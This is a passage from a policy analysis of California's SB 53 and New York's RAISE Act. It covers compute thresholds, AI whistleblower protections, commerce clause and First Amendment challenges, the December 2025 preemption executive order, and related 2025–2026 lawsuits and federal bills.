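The act deals less well with distillation, in which a larger model is used to train a smaller one. It does not mention the larger model's compute, so the smaller model can stay below 10^26 FLOP. New York's original bill tried to close this gap. Arnold and Bernardo thought a law could avoid requiring duplicate paperwork for similar models, but that rules aimed at particular risks may need to cover distilled versions too. SB 53's incident-reporting duty is such a rule, but the act only encourages reports about models below the threshold.

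The July bill's process for updating the definition of "large developer" was closer to what Arnold and Bernardo wanted. It let the Attorney General redefine the term by regulation every year, but not extend it to poorly resourced developers or those well behind the frontier. If such developers became dangerous, the Attorney General had to propose a solution to the legislature. The September amendments replaced this power with a yearly review by the Department of Technology, whose recommendations need the legislature's approval.

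The review includes several of the recommended features. It has a fixed schedule and a stated purpose for each definition, and the department must consult academics, industry and the open-source community. The department must also consider how far in advance developers can know whether they are covered and whether outsiders can check this. According to the Assembly committee, the department may recommend replacing compute or revenue with capability tests, a change SB 1047's agency could not have made by itself. But the department's existing role is to oversee the state's own information technology projects, and SB 53 gives it no new staff.

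### Dangers that break no law

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply only to frontier developers, but they protect reports about any foundation model, including those below the compute threshold. They would therefore protect an employee who warned about a distilled model that the rest of the act does not cover.

The rules respond to a gap in section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects employees who report a violation of law to the government or within their company. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the working group's draft, pointed out that a serious danger may not violate any law. They gave an example in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, in which a company releases a model even though safety tests show that it can give a user who bypasses its safeguards extremely effective help in making a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, section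 1102.5 does not protect an employee who alerts the government.

Bullock and Arnold proposed protecting anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Federal employees already have this protection, and Illinois has a similar rule for all employees. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 called such wording subjective and said existing law was enough. But the state law they cited concerns unsafe working conditions, and the federal one, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, deals mainly with securities, so neither clearly covers a lawful product that endangers the public.

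SB 53 adopted almost the same phrase but added the condition that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one of the ways the act lists. The biological weapon in the earlier example could qualify, but Bullock and Arnold's example of a model that gives terrorists excellent instructions for conventional explosives would not, even if hundreds of people might die.

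SB 53 also has gaps in how it covers cyberattacks. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that releases a model with weak safeguards and misrepresents its test results. The model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under SB 53, that damage would be too small to count as a catastrophic risk unless many people were also hurt, and the model would have to act without meaningful human oversight. The July version of the bill also covered models that assist in a cyberattack. An employee who reported the false statements might still be protected, but only if the statements concerned catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its own framework.

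### Company policies and who is protected

The working group's draft seemed to suggest protecting reports of dangerous conduct only when the conduct broke company policy. Bullock and Arnold objected that this would discourage companies from adopting strict policies, since a company with no policy could not break one. The final report kept similar wording, but SB 53 protects reports of a qualifying danger whether or not the company has broken its own rules.

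Because the act requires a large developer to follow its published framework, departing from it violates state law. Employees can therefore report a departure under section 1102.5, even if they work outside safety teams. But the requirement also partly brings back the incentive they feared, because it gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover an engineer on another team who discovers a lawful but catastrophic danger. Bullock and Arnold had called an earlier version's coverage close to ideal because it included contractors and unpaid advisers, as SB 1047 had for those working on critical risks. The September amendments removed contractors, so outside auditors and testers lack the protection, even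 though developers must explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk.

Covered employees have strong remedies. They need only show that their report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway. A court can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

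### Reporting channels and nondisclosure agreements

Bullock and Arnold thought that what the government does with a warning may matter even more than protection from retaliation. They wanted a secure hotline or office, with procedures for sharing information and acting on it. A trusted channel would also reassure companies worried about trade secrets.

SB 53 uses the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline instead of creating a specialist office. The Attorney General may pass reports to other authorities and must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, but the act sets no deadline for investigating a warning. The act has more specific rules for large developers, which must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any who are accused.

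Secrecy agreements can defeat these protections. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, but other companies could still write similar ones. Bullock and Arnold argued that even an unenforceable agreement can frighten an employee into silence. They wanted the law to prevent contracts from waiving a whistleblower's rights.

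Bullock and Arnold had criticised an early version of SB 53 for banning restrictive company policies without mentioning individual contracts. The final act closes that gap for covered employees by barring frontier developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a protected report. Their preferred wording would also have expressly prevented companies from sending disputes to private arbitration, which the final act does not do.

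Employees who report a danger may still face trade secret claims. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who confidentially disclose a secret to the government, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law, so it may not cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. SB 53's ban on retaliation might stop the company from suing, but SB 53 grants no express immunity.

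The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2025, is closer to Bullock and Arnold's proposals than SB 53 is. It would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers without SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds. It would also protect reports of security flaws that could let outsiders steal a model's weights, make contractual waivers unenforceable, and apply outside California.

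## The RAISE Act: whether states may regulate frontier AI

Companies that train frontier models usually offer them in every state, so New York's rules for building such models affect people far from New York. Congress could pass a law to displace those rules. Critics of the RAISE Act argue that no such law is needed, because the dormant commerce clause already forbids much of what New York has done.

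### The commerce clause case against the act

In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) criticised the version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025. Both write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. They think that Congress should govern the national market for AI models and that states should punish harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination.

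Courts have used the doctrine against laws that favour local businesses over outsiders, laws that burden interstate trade far more than they help the state, and laws that control conduct entirely outside the state. Perault and Ramaswamy rely on the last two categories, because few AI bills treat out-of-state developers worse than local ones.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that developers cannot escape the act's burden. A company trains one model for the whole country and cannot write a safety protocol for its New York business alone. It can't easily pass on the cost either, since the leading models all have free versions. They argue that small companies suffer most because many have no lawyers, and cite a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that small companies' profits fell by 12% afterwards and large companies' by less than 5%. They also argue that a developer that must study catastrophic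 risks may neglect everyday safety problems that affect more people, and that the act might stop it from releasing a model at all.

They see little local benefit to weigh against these costs. They doubt that the protocols, tests and disclosures the act demands make models safer, because a malicious company could complete the paperwork and still sell a harmful product. Rules about a particular technology also become outdated quickly. Within months of RAISE's introduction, the legislature had to amend it to deal with distillation.

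Their remaining argument is about effects outside the state. RAISE covers only models with some connection to New York, but a developer in Washington State could be covered because another company used its model in a New York service. If the developer had published the model's weights, it could not prevent this, and users could easily evade a ban on use in New York. A federal judge accepted similar reasoning about the internet in American Libraries Association v. Pataki (1997). The judge struck down a New York law on online material harmful to minors, partly because publishers could not keep their pages out of the state. More recently, the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the price of drug sales outside Minnesota.

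Parts of this argument don't fit RAISE well. Few start-ups would have met the June bill's $100 million spending threshold. Perault and Ramaswamy also write that no provision of the act strengthens protection against harmful AI, yet they fear it could block a release because it bans deploying a model when doing so would create an unreasonable risk. The 2026 amendment removed that ban, which was both the act's heaviest burden and its most direct safety benefit.

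### Ross, Pike and Bullock's reply

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, replies with two Supreme Court cases. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that banned in-state sales of pork if farmers had kept the breeding pigs in spaces too small to turn around in. Californians buy most of their pork from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The Court rejected the challenge. Bullock reads Ross to mean that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it purposely discriminates against outsiders to help local businesses.

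Critics prefer Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), which held that a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state instead of just across the border in California. The company would have had to build a packing plant costing about $200,000, and the state's only interest was to protect and enhance the reputation of its growers, so the Court struck down the order.

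Bullock thinks RAISE would pass this test as well. The Court noted in Pike that it was not dealing with a safety law, and that it had long accepted local safety regulation. Whether RAISE makes New Yorkers safer is a policy question that their legislature has already answered, and he doubts a federal court would replace that answer with its own.

The reply is strong on the size of the burden. According to Perault and Ramaswamy, the pork producers lost despite facing a 9.2% cost increase. For a developer with $500 million in annual costs, a comparable burden would be $46 million a year spent on complying with RAISE. Publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents should cost far less, especially since Bullock says every frontier developer already publishes such a protocol. This existing practice also supports the critics' claim that the law adds little, but under Pike a small benefit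 is enough if the burden is also small. Ross also weakens the argument about effects outside the state, because the Court declined to strike down California's law merely for changing how farmers worked elsewhere.

Bullock's summary of Ross makes the case sound more final than it was. Only three justices thought courts should not weigh costs against benefits in such a case, and the other six still accepted Pike balancing. Four of those six, led by Chief Justice Roberts, thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. These four would have sent the case back to a lower court, not invalidated the law as Perault and Ramaswamy write. Justice Barrett agreed with them about the burden but voted against the producers because she thought no judge could weigh it against a moral interest in animal welfare. Judges may find safety easier to weigh than morality, which would help a challenger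 with good evidence that RAISE does little to improve safety.

The Court has also struck down state safety laws. In Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines (1959), it rejected an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks, partly because another state required straight ones. RAISE does not currently create such a conflict, since New York copied most of SB 53. But Bullock's short reply does not address developers that publish their models' weights and so cannot withdraw from New York. This is probably the critics' best argument for treating AI differently from pork, since a farmer who dislikes California's rules can stop selling there.

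In November, Bullock reported LawAI's view that the commerce clause argument was "legally meritless" against the laws named in a leaked draft order, Colorado's AI Act and SB 53. In December, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock 2025) returned to the argument and called it "legally dubious" against the laws that critics most often cite. Bullock gave no reason for the change and still thought the argument unlikely to succeed. Both texts promised a fuller analysis within weeks, but LawAI does not appear to have published one by December 2026.

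Critics have meanwhile looked for other arguments. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, July 2026) proposes a broader constitutional limit on state laws that obstruct a national approach to AI. Frazier finds the principle in more than a century of Supreme Court decisions but concedes that it has had no name until now, so a judge would have to accept his reading of those cases before applying it.

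### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. Bullock explains that an agency can displace state law by regulation if Congress has given it the power, but an executive order only instructs federal officials. The order therefore cannot cancel SB 53 or RAISE, and it contains no claim to do so. The final text also dropped the draft's criticism of SB 53. Bullock thought this made it "merely probable", rather than "virtually certain", that the administration would target SB 53, and he expected RAISE to be at similar risk.

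The order told the Justice Department to set up a litigation task force to sue states over their AI laws. It suggested two grounds, the commerce clause and conflict with existing federal regulations. Bullock thought the second would achieve little because few federal regulations on AI exist and companies could already have sued on that ground. He accepted that the task force might eventually defeat some state law, but he would have been "somewhat surprised" if it found a strong general argument that everyone else had missed.

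He expected the funding condition to have the most practical effect. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold certain broadband grants from states that had them. The condition covers money for uses other than building networks, which may make up more than $21 billion of the $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021. Congress set a formula for dividing these funds and did not authorise the department to withhold them over AI policy. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island had ruled against a similar attempt to make transport grants depend on help with immigration enforcement.

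Bullock was nevertheless least certain about this part of the order. In November he had expected states to argue that withholding the money was arbitrary, but by December he had found that the broadband statute exempts these decisions from the law under which states would normally bring that claim. Another clause lets courts overturn the decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct, although states might get around this limit by arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. He gave the states at least a decent chance and wrote that nobody knew for sure. Even a state that expected to win might drop an AI bill to avoid years of delay, though California and New York can better afford to lose the money than small rural states can.

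The order's disclosure standard would affect SB 53 and RAISE most directly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider adopting federal AI model reporting rules that would override conflicting state laws. Bullock was most confident that this would fail. The FCC regulates telecommunications, AI is not a telecommunications service, and the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to find broad new powers in old statutes. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, thought the FCC was highly unlikely to succeed.

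The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to state that its ban on deceptive business practices overrides some state AI laws. The target was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the administration said would force models to produce false results. A policy statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, though companies could cite it in court. Bullock thought the states would probably win such a case, because Colorado's law prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful and did not require any false output. The deception theory has little bearing on laws about catastrophic risk.

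### What Congress should preempt

Congress can override state AI laws, which the president cannot do, and it nearly did so in 2025. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on almost all state laws that specifically regulate AI. Senators shortened it to five years and tied it to broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) objects mainly to the moratorium's breadth. He agrees that the federal government would ideally lead on frontier AI, since its development is largely a matter of interstate commerce. But he argues that nobody can divide authority over a new technology in advance. When Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it preempted state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but not those on airport zoning and lost luggage. Authority over electricity took longer to divide. States began to replace cities as the main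 regulators in 1907, and Congress took over regulating interstate wholesale sales in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on them.

That history also gives the critics some support, because the courts limited state power over electricity before Congress had decided what to do. But the courts limited it for only one kind of transaction, decades after the technology arrived, which is much closer to Bullock's approach than to a moratorium.

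He proposes that Congress preempt only the kinds of state law that it replaces with federal law or has specifically decided nobody should make. If Congress enacted transparency rules and whistleblower protection for frontier developers, it could preempt the sections of SB 53 on those subjects and similar laws in other states, but not state rules on self-driving cars. He suggests limiting preemption to about two years so that Congress can revise the division between federal and state authority as it learns more.

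California's ordinary whistleblower law protects employees who report that a developer has departed from its safety framework only if the departure is illegal. If Congress cancelled the duty to follow a framework without replacing it, employees could lose that protection even though the whistleblower law itself was unchanged. An equivalent federal duty would preserve the protection.

There is a serious case for Congress to act earlier and more broadly. Bullock accepts that premature rules can become entrenched and shape an industry long after their purpose has gone. A large state can also set standards for the whole country, because companies may find it easier to follow its rules everywhere, and people in other states cannot vote its legislators out. Bullock's method also requires Congress to legislate repeatedly, although he thinks it will most likely pass nothing. If a two-year limit expired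 during a deadlock, the old state laws could return without a new federal decision.

Bullock replies that bad state laws create support for preempting them, whereas a long ban would stop everyone from learning which laws work. His example is Colorado's AI Act, which increased support for federal action before it took effect. Colorado later repealed and replaced it, which suggests that states can correct their mistakes, though by then the state also faced a lawsuit that the federal government had joined. State frontier laws also differ less than talk of a patchwork implies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks across the California and New York laws and bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

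Preemption bills often exempt "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that do not single out AI. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) thinks SB 53 would probably not qualify, because it puts new duties specifically on AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify, because it bans the unauthorised copying of an artist's voice by any technology, but legislators passed it because of AI. It is also unclear whether an older law would be exempt if it burdens AI more than other products. Bullock found no court decisions that settle these questions and expects courts to disagree. A bill with this exemption would probably leave ordinary negligence law in place but preempt a statute imposing strict liability on frontier developers, as Weil wanted.

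### Lawsuits and federal bills in 2026

The Justice Department announced its litigation task force in January 2026, according to Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*. The article argues that the order's commerce clause strategy rests on outdated assumptions. The first major case came from a company, Elon Musk's xAI, which sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April with claims under the Commerce Clause, the First Amendment and the guarantees of due process and equal protection. The United States joined the case on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the first time the department had intervened in a challenge to a state AI law.

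The government emphasised equal protection rather than the commerce clause. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This may be partly because federal law gives the government an automatic right to join equal protection cases that it certifies as important. The argument does not apply to SB 53 or RAISE, which do not regulate discrimination.

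The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no ruling on the constitutional claims by mid-November 2026. The judge paused the case with both sides' agreement, and Colorado may not enforce the act or any replacement passed in the same session until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules. On 14 May the governor signed the replacement, a narrower law on automated decisions. It was expected to start on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delayed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

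No one appears to have challenged SB 53 in court as of December 2026, and RAISE does not take effect until January. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act more than eight months ago, so a developer that wants to block it may already have waited too long for an early injunction. xAI sued Minnesota in July over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, and the Justice Department supported it, as Constantin reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). The judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

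xAI based the Minnesota case on the First Amendment, which may threaten SB 53 and RAISE more than the commerce clause does. Both laws now consist largely of disclosure duties, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Perault and Ramaswamy point to Ninth Circuit decisions against disclosure laws for social media. Courts are usually more tolerant when a law requires a business to state uncontroversial facts. An incident report probably meets that description, but a framework explaining how a company judges catastrophic risk contains more opinion. None of Bullock's four texts from late 2025 addresses the objection.

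The Ninth Circuit may soon provide guidance. A district court refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and xAI appealed. California argues that the law serves an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A ruling for xAI would encourage a challenge to SB 53, though it would not bind courts in New York.

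In June 2026, a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft bill that is closer to Bullock's approach than the moratorium was. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft offers federal duties in exchange for preemption, but the bar would last a year longer than Bullock suggested, and its wording could also cover state laws on model development that are unrelated to catastrophic risk. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn's competing bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would let states give children and consumers stronger protection.

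In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties were still urging Congress to create a federal framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Meanwhile, New York is preparing to enforce its own laws. Its attorney general, Letitia James, set up an AI unit in November, about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).
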